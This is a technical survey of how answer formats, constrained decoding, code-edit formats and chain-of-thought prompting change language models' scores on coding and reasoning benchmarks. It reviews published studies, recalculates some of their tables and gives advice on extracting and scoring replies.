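Constrained decoding prevents most malformed replies while the model is still writing. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The software checks the candidates against a grammar, which is a formal description of the format. It sets the probability of any token that would break the format to zero and rescales the others. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the rule in a form equivalent to this:

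p_constrained(token) ∝ p(token) × (1 if the format allows the token, 0 if not).

Suppose the format allows only a number at some point, and the model gives a probability of 0.7 to "First", 0.2 to "12" and 0.1 to "8". Without the constraint, the model would probably start explaining its steps. The constraint lowers "First" to zero and raises "12" to 0.67 and "8" to 0.33, so the model has to answer immediately. Because the software looks only one token ahead, it can also steer the model into valid text that the model would hardly ever have written otherwise.

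Constrained decoding controls the form of a reply but doesn't make the content correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on filling in JSON fields. Every model produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing the format changed the accuracy of three models by −0.7 to +3.3 points. Similarly, a valid JSON field can contain a program that doesn't run. A grammar for the programming language could rule out some broken programs, but Lee and colleagues say their findings should not be extended to such grammars.

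### What a format can cost

A required format can lower accuracy because the model has to solve the problem and obey the format in the same text. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this effect. None of its tasks involved coding. Three tested reasoning: solving school-level math word problems (GSM8K), joining the last letters of a list of words, and keeping track of objects as people swap them. Four tested classification, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases.

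Tam and colleagues compared free-text answers with three ways of getting formatted ones: constrained decoding, an instruction to use a format, and a two-step method in which the model answers freely and then converts its answer. On the reasoning tasks, accuracy generally fell as the format restrictions tightened, and the two-step method came close to free text. On the classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better, possibly because it limited the model to the allowed answers.

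The order of the fields explains one of the largest losses. On the last-letter task, every reply that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave in JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field. A model writes from beginning to end, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it.

Extraction failures probably explain why Claude 3 Haiku's GSM8K score fell from 87.0% when the prompt just asked for JSON to 23.4% when it also specified the fields. Tam and colleagues counted 60.1% of replies as unreadable for the same model, task and format, nearly the size of that drop. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 74.7% to 49.3% on the same comparison with almost no unreadable replies, so something else must have caused its drop.

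Lee and colleagues tested whether the damage comes from constrained decoding or from the request for a format. Their tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and open-ended writing, again with no coding. They asked six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and four closed ones to answer in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, with and without constrained decoding.

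On the three reasoning tests, the open models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points on average when the prompt only requested a format. Across these models, average accuracy fell from 61.5% in free text to 57.3% with a requested format and 55.7% when constrained decoding enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve the answers.

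Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points on average when asked for a specific format, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2. But GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on the mathematics problems when a constraint forced it to use XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholder text. The open models had at most 32 billion parameters and the closed ones were small, fast versions, so the results may not hold for the largest models of either kind.

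Letting the open models reason first recovered most of the loss. When a model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second step, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in two. Private reasoning before the formatted answer helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11, and it did not repair the losses in writing quality. Length probably explains the losses, since 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free answers to the same questions. Answers were most likely to turn from right to wrong when the format changed their length the most.

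A similar method works inside constrained decoding. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) has the model write an unconstrained draft, then produce the constrained answer with that draft in its context. Average accuracy over six models and four datasets rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

### Tests on code

Direct tests with code are fewer, and some are old. Aider gave four models 133 Python exercises, allowed one attempt at each, and ran each setup five times. The models returned the whole file either in a marked block or in a JSON field next to a short explanation. Aider shows the results as a chart, and Willison (2024) gives some of the figures in *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 60.5% of the exercises with the marked block and 54.1% with JSON, and DeepSeek Coder V2 solved 60.6% and 51.1%. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored nearly the same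 with both, at 60.0% and 59.6%.

OpenAI's strict mode, which enforces a JSON layout, did not help the one model that supported it. Most of the models made more syntax errors in JSON. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made none in either format but still scored lower with JSON, so syntax errors from escaping can't explain its lower score. In 2023, Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* had also found that more complex formats led to worse code and more replies that broke the format.

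All of these models are now several generations old. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that recent closed models may lose little or no performance when they answer in JSON, but the tasks in that study didn't require the models to escape code. For a benchmark of single functions, a marked code block is still the safer choice because it needs no escaping.

JSON can help when it replaces code that a model writes badly. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) tested four open models on 20 requests to search a codebase, for example for every path from user input to a database call. The models either wrote the search in a specialised query language or filled in a short JSON form, which an ordinary program turned into a query. With the form, Llama 3.3 70B rose from 30% to 55% correct and Qwen 2.5 72B from 43% to 58%. The two smaller models gained only three to five points, and more than a third of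 their attempts with the form failed to run. Part of the gain comes from the work of the person who designed the form.

Xue and colleagues tested how much MBPP's markers matter for diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in flexible order. They scored each model on 500 MBPP problems, once with the usual [BEGIN] and [DONE] and once with a plain Python code block, keeping everything else the same. The score of their smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, rose from 23.2% to 29.4%, a gain of 31 problems. An earlier training checkpoint of the same model gained only 1.2 points.

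The gain shrank as models grew, and two of the largest models instead lost 1.0 and 1.4 points. Those losses amount to five and seven problems, so chance could explain them. The code block helped in 12 of the 14 comparisons, which makes a small overall benefit plausible for models of this type. The choice of markers also changed which checkpoint of the 9-billion-parameter model scored higher. The checkpoint with more training led 52.0% to 50.2% with the usual markers but trailed 51.0% to 52.2% with the code block.

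The format of the question seems to matter less than the format of the answer, at least for a strong model. In *PromptResponse*, Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026) rewrote the HumanEval prompts in JSON, Markdown and YAML without changing the wording of the tasks. GPT-4o attempted each version of each task ten times. The average pass rates were 90.1% for JSON, 89.0% for Markdown, 88.6% for the original prompts and 87.3% for YAML. JSON's lead over the original prompts amounts to two or three of the 164 tasks.

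For a fifth version, Thureck and colleagues asked a small Mistral model to make the task descriptions clearer, but the score was much lower, at 74.8%. GPT-4o failed 18.3% of the rewritten tasks on all ten attempts, compared with 3.7% of the originals, which suggests that the rewriting damaged some of the descriptions. Every version included an instruction to return only the function, and the evaluators took the first answer in each reply and removed any backticks.

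### Edits to existing files

When a task involves a long file, returning the whole file costs many tokens, so coding agents usually ask for edits. In a search-and-replace edit, the model copies the old lines exactly and then writes the new ones. This edit changes the list function so that it adds up odd numbers in odd positions:

```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)
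=======
    return sum(x for x in lst[1::2] if x % 2 == 1)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

A unified diff is the format that the version-control program Git uses to show changes. It marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign, and it normally gives line numbers.

A correct edit can still fail to apply. *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents fix several bugs, gives its editing model the typical rule that the search text must match the file exactly, including spaces, and occur only once. A missing comment or different indentation breaks the match. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) isolated the effect of the format by using a program, not a model, to convert 97 correct edits into search-and-replace form. Eleven failed because the search text matched several places. Unified diffs all applied, but they needed more tokens than the compact format the paper proposes.

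Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports a much larger effect on 89 tasks that required moving a method out of a class in a long file. GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% with search-and-replace edits and 61% with unified diffs without line numbers. Aider attributes the gain to the model writing less "lazy" code, where a comment replaces required lines. Such comments appeared in 12 tasks with search-and-replace edits and 4 with unified diffs, but about 36 more tasks passed, so most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps from edits that applied more reliably.

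Results also depend on how closely the software requires an edit to match the existing code. Turning off flexible matching in Aider raised editing errors ninefold on its original exercises. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an edit tool that tries nine kinds of match in turn. It starts with an exact match, then ignores differences in spacing. Some later steps accept a passage if its first and last lines match and its middle is roughly similar. Looser matching lets more edits succeed but could change the wrong passage.

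No edit format is best in every study. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that a style like the unified diff reduced accuracy, the opposite of Aider's result with GPT-4 Turbo. It also warns that a search-and-replace edit can fail if the file contains the markers used to delimit the edit. *SWE-Edit* (2026) recommends search-and-replace for small local changes and rewriting the whole file for complex restructuring, and trains a model to choose between them. According to Aider's *Editing format*, the whole-file format is the easiest for models, and Aider uses it by default for less familiar models.

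When an agent can retry failed edits, its score often hides the failures. In *CODESTRUCT* (2026), removing a tool that edits units of code such as functions forced GPT-5-mini back to exact text matching. Its accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but its costs rose by 38.7% because it needed more attempts. Evaluators should therefore report cost and the rate of failed edits alongside the pass rate. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, which covers 225 exercises, lists the share of problems on which the model followed the edit format.

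### Telling format failures from lack of ability

Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, describe a model whose score on a non-coding task depended almost entirely on the format. The model read about a planned product or policy change and had to recommend one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. They had fine-tuned it from Qwen3-32B, an open model, for their own application. On the same 11 cases, with the same scoring code, it got 73% right with the application's prompt and 0% with a generic request for a verdict.

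With the generic prompt, the models Khedar and colleagues tested gave labels such as `delay_release` and `proceed_with_mitigations`, and the scoring code counted any label outside the five as wrong. A human reader would have accepted `delay_release` as "delay". Khedar and colleagues explain that fine-tuning had tied the model's output format to the application's prompt. The 0% is therefore almost no evidence about the model's judgement. The 73% is also imprecise, since eight right out of 11 is compatible with a true rate from 43% to 90%.

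Khedar and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model follows the format next to its accuracy. The two are connected:

accuracy = share of replies in the required format × accuracy among those replies.

On the full set of 50 cases, a fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B scored 6%, while the untuned version scored 46%. All of the untuned model's replies were readable, but only 15 of the fine-tuned model's were. Three of those 15 were right, an accuracy of 20%, which is what guessing among five labels would give. Even that 20% may overstate the fine-tuned model's accuracy, because the replies that follow the format may come from the easier cases.

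The only reliable way to find out why a model failed is to read the failures, so an evaluator needs to save each raw reply, extracted program and error message. Sorting the failures by error type groups the likely extraction problems, but the sample to read should also include wrong answers, since extracting a truncated function or an outdated draft can produce one. For each sampled failure, the evaluator copies by hand the program that the model evidently meant to submit and runs the tests on it. If it passes, the extraction rule caused the failure.

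Repairing a reply's format must not improve the program. Removing backticks or a sentence of explanation is fair, because anyone copying the code would do the same. Adding a missing `return` line is programming, so the item should stay a failure. If the reply hit the token limit, however, the evaluator should rerun the item with a higher limit. If the evaluation is also meant to measure format, as in a test of an agent that must produce working edits, a malformed reply should count as a failure.

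Lee and colleagues found through such an inspection that their scoring had exaggerated the loss from structured formats. The fixed rules they first used to extract answers to the mathematics problems failed more often on structured replies than on free text. The rules marked "10%" wrong when the reference answer was 10, and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" wrong when it was "3,5,7". Replacing the rules with a language model that judged whether two answers were equivalent reduced the average loss from 10.1 points to 6.6. They did not write a separate rule for each format, because that could have made the scoring more lenient for some formats than others.

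An evaluator who corrects an extraction rule should apply the new rule to the saved replies from every model under every prompt. Applying it only where a score looked suspiciously low would favour the models the evaluator expected to do well.

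## Asking the model to reason before it writes code

A prompt can ask the model to work through the task in words before it writes the function. The extra text changes the program that follows and gives the software that extracts the code more to search through, so scores can go up or down. In CodePromptEval, the instruction to reason step by step had no significant effect on any of the three models, while other studies report gains of 20 points or more. Much of that difference depends on the model.

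### Why written steps can help

Most language models are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed stack of layers to produce the next token. Each layer does many calculations in parallel but needs the results of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can carry out before it produces a token. The model can then use that token as input to another pass through all its layers.

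Suppose a model is given five objects in a row and a list of a hundred reshufflings to apply to them. If it has to give the final arrangement immediately, it must compute all hundred steps in one pass, but writing down the arrangement after each reshuffling splits the work into a hundred easy passes.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a general version of this. They compared transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, and showed that

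SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1].

The left side is the set of problems that circuits with about T(n) gates can solve on inputs of length n. The right side is the set of problems that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve if it first writes about T(n) intermediate tokens. The other two terms mean that the length of the model's internal vectors needs to grow only with the logarithm of n, and that its numbers can keep a fixed precision. In the proof, each intermediate token is the output of one gate. Attention looks up the gate's inputs among the earlier tokens, and the rest of the layer combines them.

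Without written steps, a transformer of this kind can't tell whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A very short chain doesn't help much. If the model writes T binary tokens, there are 2^T possible chains, and a parallel circuit could check all of them at once. When T is log₂ n, where n is the input length, there are only n chains, so the circuit stays small and shallow. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likewise concludes that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, while a number proportional to the input length adds real power on sequential problems.

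Li and colleagues also ran experiments that separate the effect of extra computation from that of extra information. They trained small transformers from scratch on problems such as the reshuffling task. Some models learned to write the partial results before the answer. Others, in a condition called "hint", got the same partial results as training targets but could not write them down and read them back. On the reshuffling task, accuracy without written steps mostly stayed near 20%, the chance level for picking one of five objects. Models that wrote the partial results solved the task once they had more than a few layers. The hint models had seen the same information, so they did worse because they had less computation available.

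An earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite, fits this account. A model told to write a row of dots instead of reasoning did no better than one that answered directly, which suggests that extra tokens help only when they hold intermediate results.

None of this shows that a general-purpose model uses its steps well just because the prompt asked for them. Asking for reasoning probably matters less for code than for arithmetic, because a program is itself a series of written steps, and the model can read the earlier lines as it writes each new one. A one-number answer to a maths question has no such steps. Asking for reasoning can still help the model choose a method before it writes the first line, which is valuable because it can't change a line it has already written.

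### One task, four prompts

Pujar, Ceka and colleagues (2025), in *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*, divide reasoning prompts for code into two kinds. Some ask for a plan in ordinary language, and others ask for a plan built from programming structures. For the list task from HumanEval, with its signature and docstring always in the prompt, the options look like this:

| Prompt | Text added to the task | What the model writes |
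|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Return only the completed function." | The function |
| Zero-shot CoT | "Let's think step by step." | Free-form reasoning, then the function |
| Plan first | "List the steps needed to solve this." A later request supplies the plan and asks for code. | A numbered plan, then the function |
| Structured CoT | The same, but the plan must name the input and output and use only sequences, branches and loops | A plan shaped like a program, then the function |

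An ordinary plan might read:

```
1. Start a total at 0.
2. Go through the list.
3. Check the position and whether the number is odd.
4. Add the number to the total.
5. Return the total.
```

The structured version would be:

```
Input: lst, a list of whole numbers
Output: total, a whole number
1: set total to 0
2: for each index i of lst:
3:     if i is even and lst[i] is odd:
4:         add lst[i] to total
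5: return total
```

Step 4 of the ordinary plan could apply to every number or only to those that pass the check. The indentation in the structured plan shows which numbers it applies to.

Either plan can also be wrong. If line 3 said "if i is odd", a function that followed it faithfully would return 1 for [5, 8, 7, 1], where the test expects 12. Let q be the probability that the plan is right, a the probability of correct code after a right plan, and b the probability of correct code after a wrong one. Then

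pass@1 with a plan = q·a + (1 − q)·b.

Suppose a model writes correct code 90% of the time when its plan is right and 10% of the time when its plan is wrong. If it solves 60% of tasks directly, it gains from planning when more than 62.5% of its plans are right. A model that already solves 95% directly would need about 97% of its plans to be right, even if it wrote correct code from 98% of its right plans. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same instruction can help a weak model and hurt a strong one.

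Small changes to a prompt can also change the model's plan. In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) show two replies by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to a scheduling task in which the shortest of the waiting jobs goes first. The model first planned to sort all jobs by length, which ignores when they arrive. When the same text had irregular capital letters, it planned to track the current time instead. This plan was better, but its program never removes a finished job from the list and would run forever. After testing six models on two difficult benchmarks, Liu and colleagues concluded that the benefit of CoT depends on the model family, the task and how explicit the prompt is.

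### Structured CoT in 2023

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), a separate group, introduced structured CoT in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*. They started from the old result that sequences, branches and loops are enough to build any program, and reasoned that a plan made of the same parts should be easier to turn into code. They prompt the same model twice, first with three solved examples and a request for a structured plan, then with that plan, a warning that it may contain errors, and a request for the program. The warning is meant to raise b in the formula.

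Here are the pass@1 scores for ChatGPT in its March 2023 version, with MBCPP as a C++ counterpart of MBPP:

| Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | MBCPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 49.7% | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Three solved examples | 52.5% | 40.0% | 52.6% |
| Examples with ordinary CoT | 53.3% | 41.8% | 53.5% |
| Examples with structured CoT | 60.6% | 47.0% | 57.1% |

The paper reports that structured CoT scored up to 13.79% higher than ordinary CoT in relative terms. On HumanEval, the absolute gain was 7.35 points, or about 12 of the 164 tasks. Ordinary CoT scored less than one point higher than solved examples alone. When the model had five attempts per task, structured CoT's lead over ordinary CoT shrank to 1.8 points.

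Part of structured CoT's 7.35-point gain over ordinary CoT may come from the sampling settings. With ordinary CoT, ChatGPT wrote everything at temperature 0.8. With structured CoT, it wrote the plans at 0.8 and the code at 0, and low temperatures tend to favour pass@1, as they did for Codex in 2021. In an ablation, Li and colleagues replaced the structures with ordinary steps but kept the input and output lines, and the score was 55.7%. If that variant used the same temperatures as structured CoT, which seems likely, the structures account for about 5 of the 7.35 points.

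Other checks suggest the effect is real for this model. The lead over ordinary CoT stayed above seven points across three sets of example problems and three different writers of the example plans. When the plan was full pseudocode, the score was only 55.2%, so the gain doesn't seem to come from writing the program twice.

### Six models and six benchmarks

In the 2023 experiments, one model wrote both the plan and the code. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, made a wider comparison with a different arrangement. They tested six models on six Python benchmarks: HumanEval, MBPP, two smaller sets called OpenEval and CodeHarmony, the harder hand-written MHPP, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks need longer programs and many library calls. Each model worked under five conditions:

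- direct generation
- zero-shot CoT, with the model's own reasoning
- a step-by-step plan written by GPT-5-Mini, which they call self-planning
- a structured plan, also written by GPT-5-Mini
- long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model

The reported mean pass@1 scores were 54.1% for direct generation, 52.0% for zero-shot CoT, 57.6% for self-planning, 56.7% for structured CoT and 58.9% for long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning used 2,000 to 7,000 tokens per problem, while the plans used 200 to 700.

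The next table gives each model's average over the six benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores:

| Model | Direct | Zero-shot CoT | Self-planning | Structured CoT | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.6% | 44.7% | 49.8% | 49.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.7% | 46.5% | 55.2% | 55.1% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56.8% | 55.1% | 58.5% | 56.2% | 58.9% |
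| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 56.9% | 52.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 | 59.8% | 59.1% | 61.1% | 60.1% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 60.0% | 54.3% | 61.6% | 60.1% | 59.9% |

The recalculation moves the overall means by less than half a point, but it corrects an error in the published table, which swaps the averages for direct generation and zero-shot CoT for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-3.5. The swap makes the model's own reasoning look harmful for all six models. These two, the weakest of the six, actually gained about one point, while the other four lost between 0.7 and 5.7. The 7B model's gain came entirely from MHPP, where it solved 46 of 210 tasks with zero-shot CoT, up from 18 with direct generation.

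Several of the benchmarks leave little room for any prompt to make a difference. GPT-5 solved only 58% of MBPP when prompted directly, five points more than GPT-3.5, although frontier models reach 95% in other setups. GPT-3.5 beat GPT-5 on CodeHarmony. When models of such different strength score similarly, the most likely explanation is that the prompts omit something the tests require, such as the interface, or that some tests are faulty.

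### Who wrote the plan

GPT-3.5's HumanEval score rose from 68.3% with direct generation to 90.2% with structured chain-of-thought, while GPT-5's fell from 95.7% to 94.5%, or two fewer tasks solved. This suggests that a structured plan brings out a good deal of unused ability in weaker models, while stronger models already use theirs.

GPT-3.5 solved 112 HumanEval tasks with zero-shot CoT, the same number as without it. It solved 148 when given a structured plan written by GPT-5-Mini, and 157 when given DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. GPT-5 also solved 157 directly. A finished plan already contains part of the solution, so much of the 22-point gain is help from a stronger model. Jin and colleagues call these conditions externally guided, but anyone who quotes only the averages could easily mistake the gain for the effect of a better prompt.

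In another experiment, they kept the plan template the same and changed the model that wrote the plans. On a version of HumanEval in 12 programming languages, the six models averaged 71.9% with no plan and 76.7% with plans from GPT-5-Mini. Plans from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model lowered the average to 69.2%. If the structure alone brought out ability the models don't otherwise show, the weaker planner should have helped at least slightly.

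Some of GPT-3.5's gain may still come from elicitation. In the 2023 experiments, ChatGPT scored 11 points higher on HumanEval when it wrote its own structured plans than when it was given only the task. Nearly three of those points came from the solved examples. That was an older version of the model with a lower starting score, so one gain can't simply be subtracted from the other. To measure the elicited part, an evaluator would have to let GPT-3.5 write its own plans in the same experiment.

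For GPT-5, the plans came from a smaller model. Its average on the 12 languages fell from 85.5% to 83.5% with the step-by-step plans and to 84.1% with the structured ones. On MHPP, however, GPT-5-Mini's step-by-step plans raised its score from 57.1% to 68.1%, a gain of 23 tasks that is unlikely to be due to chance. With its own zero-shot CoT, GPT-5 reached 61.4%. Strong models can evidently still gain from planning on harder tasks, though GPT-5 may reason privately even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so its direct score may already include some reasoning.

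Passing a plan from one model to another also adds a step where errors can occur. Jin and colleagues gave the same structured plans to a smaller and a larger model from each of three families and examined 174 cases in which only one of the two succeeded. In 37 of them, the reasoning was sound but the code didn't match it. In one case, the larger model followed the plan using `math.gcd` but didn't import `math`, while the smaller model wrote plainer code that included the import.

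### A drop that two models share

The two Qwen3 models lose the most from zero-shot CoT, but these losses look suspicious because several of the models' scores are identical. On BigCodeBench, the 30-billion-parameter and 480-billion-parameter versions both scored 31.76% with direct prompting and 14.19% with CoT. These percentages fit a set of 148 tasks, with each model going from 47 solved tasks to 21, although the paper describes a benchmark of about 1,140 tasks. On HumanEval, both models scored 85.98% with CoT.

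Jin and colleagues suggest that these models reason badly because of their mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network is active for each token. But zero-shot CoT raised the smaller model's average on the 12-language test by 1.35 points and the larger one's by 2.18. These gains count against that explanation.

A length limit or an extraction rule would explain the pattern better. Jin and colleagues kept each model's generation settings the same across conditions, but they don't report the maximum reply length or how they extracted the code. If the limit was tight, reasoning would use up tokens that the program needed, and BigCodeBench's long programs would be affected first. For comparison, Li and colleagues allowed 600 tokens for ordinary CoT and 300 for direct answers. Software that takes the first code block in a wordy reply could also test only a fragment. Someone may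 have scored one model's replies twice, but the two models' scores differ on most other benchmarks, which makes that less likely.

The saved replies are needed to decide between these causes, and the answer matters for the paper's main claim about zero-shot CoT. The two BigCodeBench drops account for more than half of the 1.8-point gap between direct generation and zero-shot CoT in the overall means, and adding the two HumanEval drops brings the share to about three quarters. Apart from these four results, asking models to think step by step made very little difference on average, much as CodePromptEval found.

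### Reasoning adds computation, not information

Jin and colleagues explain their results with conditional mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another when a third is already known. They write X for the task description, C for the reasoning and Y for the correct code:

I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C).

H is uncertainty in bits, so the formula gives how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the code. They use it as a conceptual guide and don't estimate it from data.

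The account does not explain why reasoning helps when the model writes it itself. The model produces C from X and some random sampling that is unrelated to the correct program. Once X is known, C therefore gives no further information about Y, and their conditional mutual information is zero. Similarly, the question 17 × 24 already determines the answer, 408. Writing 340 + 68 first adds no information, but it makes the last step easier for someone with limited time. A transformer has a limited number of layers, so written reasoning can raise its score without adding information.

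Mutual information also can't be negative, so it can't explain reasoning that lowers a score. On average, an ideal reader never becomes more uncertain by reading more, although Jin and colleagues say that bad reasoning can increase the remaining uncertainty. Real models are not ideal readers, so they do get worse after reading a misleading plan. The formula better suits plans from another model. For example, a plan from GPT-5-Mini may include a library function that GPT-3.5 never learned.

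### "Return only the program"

Many coding templates forbid the text that CoT asks for. The template in *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the task and then includes the instruction "You will NOT return anything except for the program." This makes the code easier to extract because there is no explanation to remove, but it also prevents a model without private reasoning from working through the problem first. Jiao and colleagues leave this instruction out for reasoning models so that those models can reason before the code block.

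In the same experiments, Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 41.1% of 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems with one program per problem, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking solved 65.4%. That 24-point gap combines differences in training, reasoning and the prompt. Running the Instruct model without the line as well would show how much the line lowers its score, but Jiao and colleagues were studying a training method and had no reason to do so.

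A template that includes both "think step by step" and "return only the code" is contradictory. The model may skip the reasoning or squeeze it into comments inside the function, yet the run will still be labeled CoT. The GPT-4o scores from *PromptResponse* in the previous section come from prompts with a code-only instruction, so they are weak evidence of what the model could do with written reasoning. A better template asks for reasoning first and then the final program in a single code block at the end, and the extraction rule takes the last block. The token limit also needs to be large enough for both the reasoning and the code.

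Removing the code-only line doesn't guarantee that a reasoning model will reason at length. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) measured how much two open reasoning models reasoned on 1,055 LiveCodeBench tasks when the prompt contained extra context. With the task alone, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 22,837 reasoning tokens on average and solved 87%. When the task was part of a longer conversation, it wrote 6,222 tokens and solved 81%. For gpt-oss-120b, the conversation cut reasoning from 10,666 tokens to 6,156 and accuracy from 89% to 83%. A long input before the task also shortened the reasoning, but lowered accuracy by only one or two points. The logs should therefore include the number of reasoning tokens, because the amount of reasoning can differ severalfold between two runs with the same instruction.

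If reasoning helps mainly on harder tasks, a harness can also use it selectively. *Intention Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Dynamic Routing for Code Generation* (2025) describes a harness that sends simple tasks straight to code generation and adds a reasoning stage only for complex ones. The resulting score measures the model and the router together.

### Planning on ARC puzzles

The ARC benchmarks test planning on problems where the main difficulty is finding the rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, without describing the task. The solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid.

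In *From Reasoning to Generalization*, Lei, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) had four reasoning models write Python programs to solve the 400 public evaluation puzzles of the original benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. The models wrote the programs either directly or after writing a plan in words. They wrote one program per puzzle in the single-attempt setup and up to 12 in repeated sampling, stopping when one reproduced the example pairs. The table shows the share of puzzles solved on the new grids.

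| Model | One attempt, code only | One attempt, plan first | Repeated sampling, code only | Repeated sampling, plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 24.50% | 22.25% | 32.50% | 30.75% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.75% | 6.25% | 14.75% | 16.75% |
| QwQ-32B | 7.25% | 5.75% | 13.50% | 14.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 4.75% | 4.50% | 7.25% | 7.75% |

Lei and colleagues provide only weak evidence that planning helps. They picked planning with repeated sampling as their best method because it did best for three of the four models. Those three gained eight, three and two puzzles, but o3-mini, by far the strongest of the four, lost seven. Planning lowered every model's score when models had a single attempt. When models could revise failed programs, planning helped only DeepSeek-R1-70B.

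This experiment is better evidence about what planning does. Without a plan, Gemini wrote programs that reproduced the example pairs for 39.5% of the puzzles, but only about a third of those programs also worked on the new grid. With a plan, its programs fitted the examples for only 21.5% of the puzzles, but about three quarters of them worked on the new grid. For o3-mini, that share rose from 60% to 82% with a plan. Planning seems to discourage programs that fit the examples without capturing the rule, like the MBPP solution that only checked for 383. Such a program does more harm in repeated sampling, because it passes the check and ends the search.

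Lei and colleagues then added prior knowledge to the prompts, including lists of the objects in each grid and likely kinds of transformation. Scores rose by 4 to 7 points. The added text gave the model part of the analysis, and the model could make a new round of attempts after each addition, so elicitation doesn't explain all of this gain either.

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to ARC-AGI. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that solved 72.9% of its semi-private puzzles, the highest verified score when the organisers announced it in February 2026. The system collects up to 29 candidate answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, using text, images and code, and a judging step picks two. During development, Land tried telling the models to reason by identifying the objects, describing the transformation and then applying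 it. He also tried named stages, hints about symmetry and rotation, and strict output formats. He reports that the system did worse on the hardest puzzles as the prompts became more prescriptive.

Land calls this a compliance tax, meaning that the models put effort into following the template that could have gone into the puzzle. He also says that a shared template pushes the candidates towards the same wrong answer. This loss of variety matters a great deal for a system that picks from 29 candidates, but less for an evaluator who takes one program per task. Land gives no scores for the discarded prompts. He did not run controlled comparisons because a full run cost about $2,400, and the models changed while he was developing the system. His observation is a good reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't show how large the effect is or whether it carries over to ordinary programming tasks.

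Land's final prompt still asks for an explanation detailed enough for someone to reconstruct the solution, followed by the answer, and one variant encourages GPT-5.2 to reason for longer. He dropped the prescribed order of thought but kept the request to think, so he did not remove CoT. Structured CoT prescribes more than a plain request to plan, so going by Land's result, it should do worst with strong models on hard problems. Jin and colleagues' results weakly support this. GPT-5 and the larger Qwen3 model both did slightly better with GPT-5-Mini's free-form plans than with its structured ones, but the differences are between one and two points, and GPT-3.5 did about equally well with both.

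## Matching the prompt to the model

Structured plans helped GPT-3.5 but not GPT-5 on HumanEval. A template that helps one model can do nothing for another, partly because developers train different models to treat prompt text in different ways.

A base model has only learned to continue text. Given the sentence "Write a function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions", it may well add another sentence to the exercise, because exercises often run to several sentences. The prompt should therefore look like the start of a document in which the right program comes next. HumanEval does this with signatures and docstrings, and MBPP does it with solved problems.

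Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on requests and good replies. The resulting model can answer a plain request, but it works best when the request follows the layout used in its training, usually between special markers. Online services normally add these markers, but someone running a downloaded model may have to add them.

Reasoning models are trained further to work through a problem at length before answering. Most have an effort setting, with levels such as low, high and max, that controls how much they reason. These models already think step by step without being asked to in the prompt.

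| Kind of model | First prompt to try | What to check if the score looks low |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Signature, docstring and a few solved problems in the same layout, ending where the code should begin | Whether the model kept writing after the function |
| Instruction-tuned | The task, the interface and a request for one code block, then a second version that asks for reasoning first | Whether the request had the model's own markers around it |
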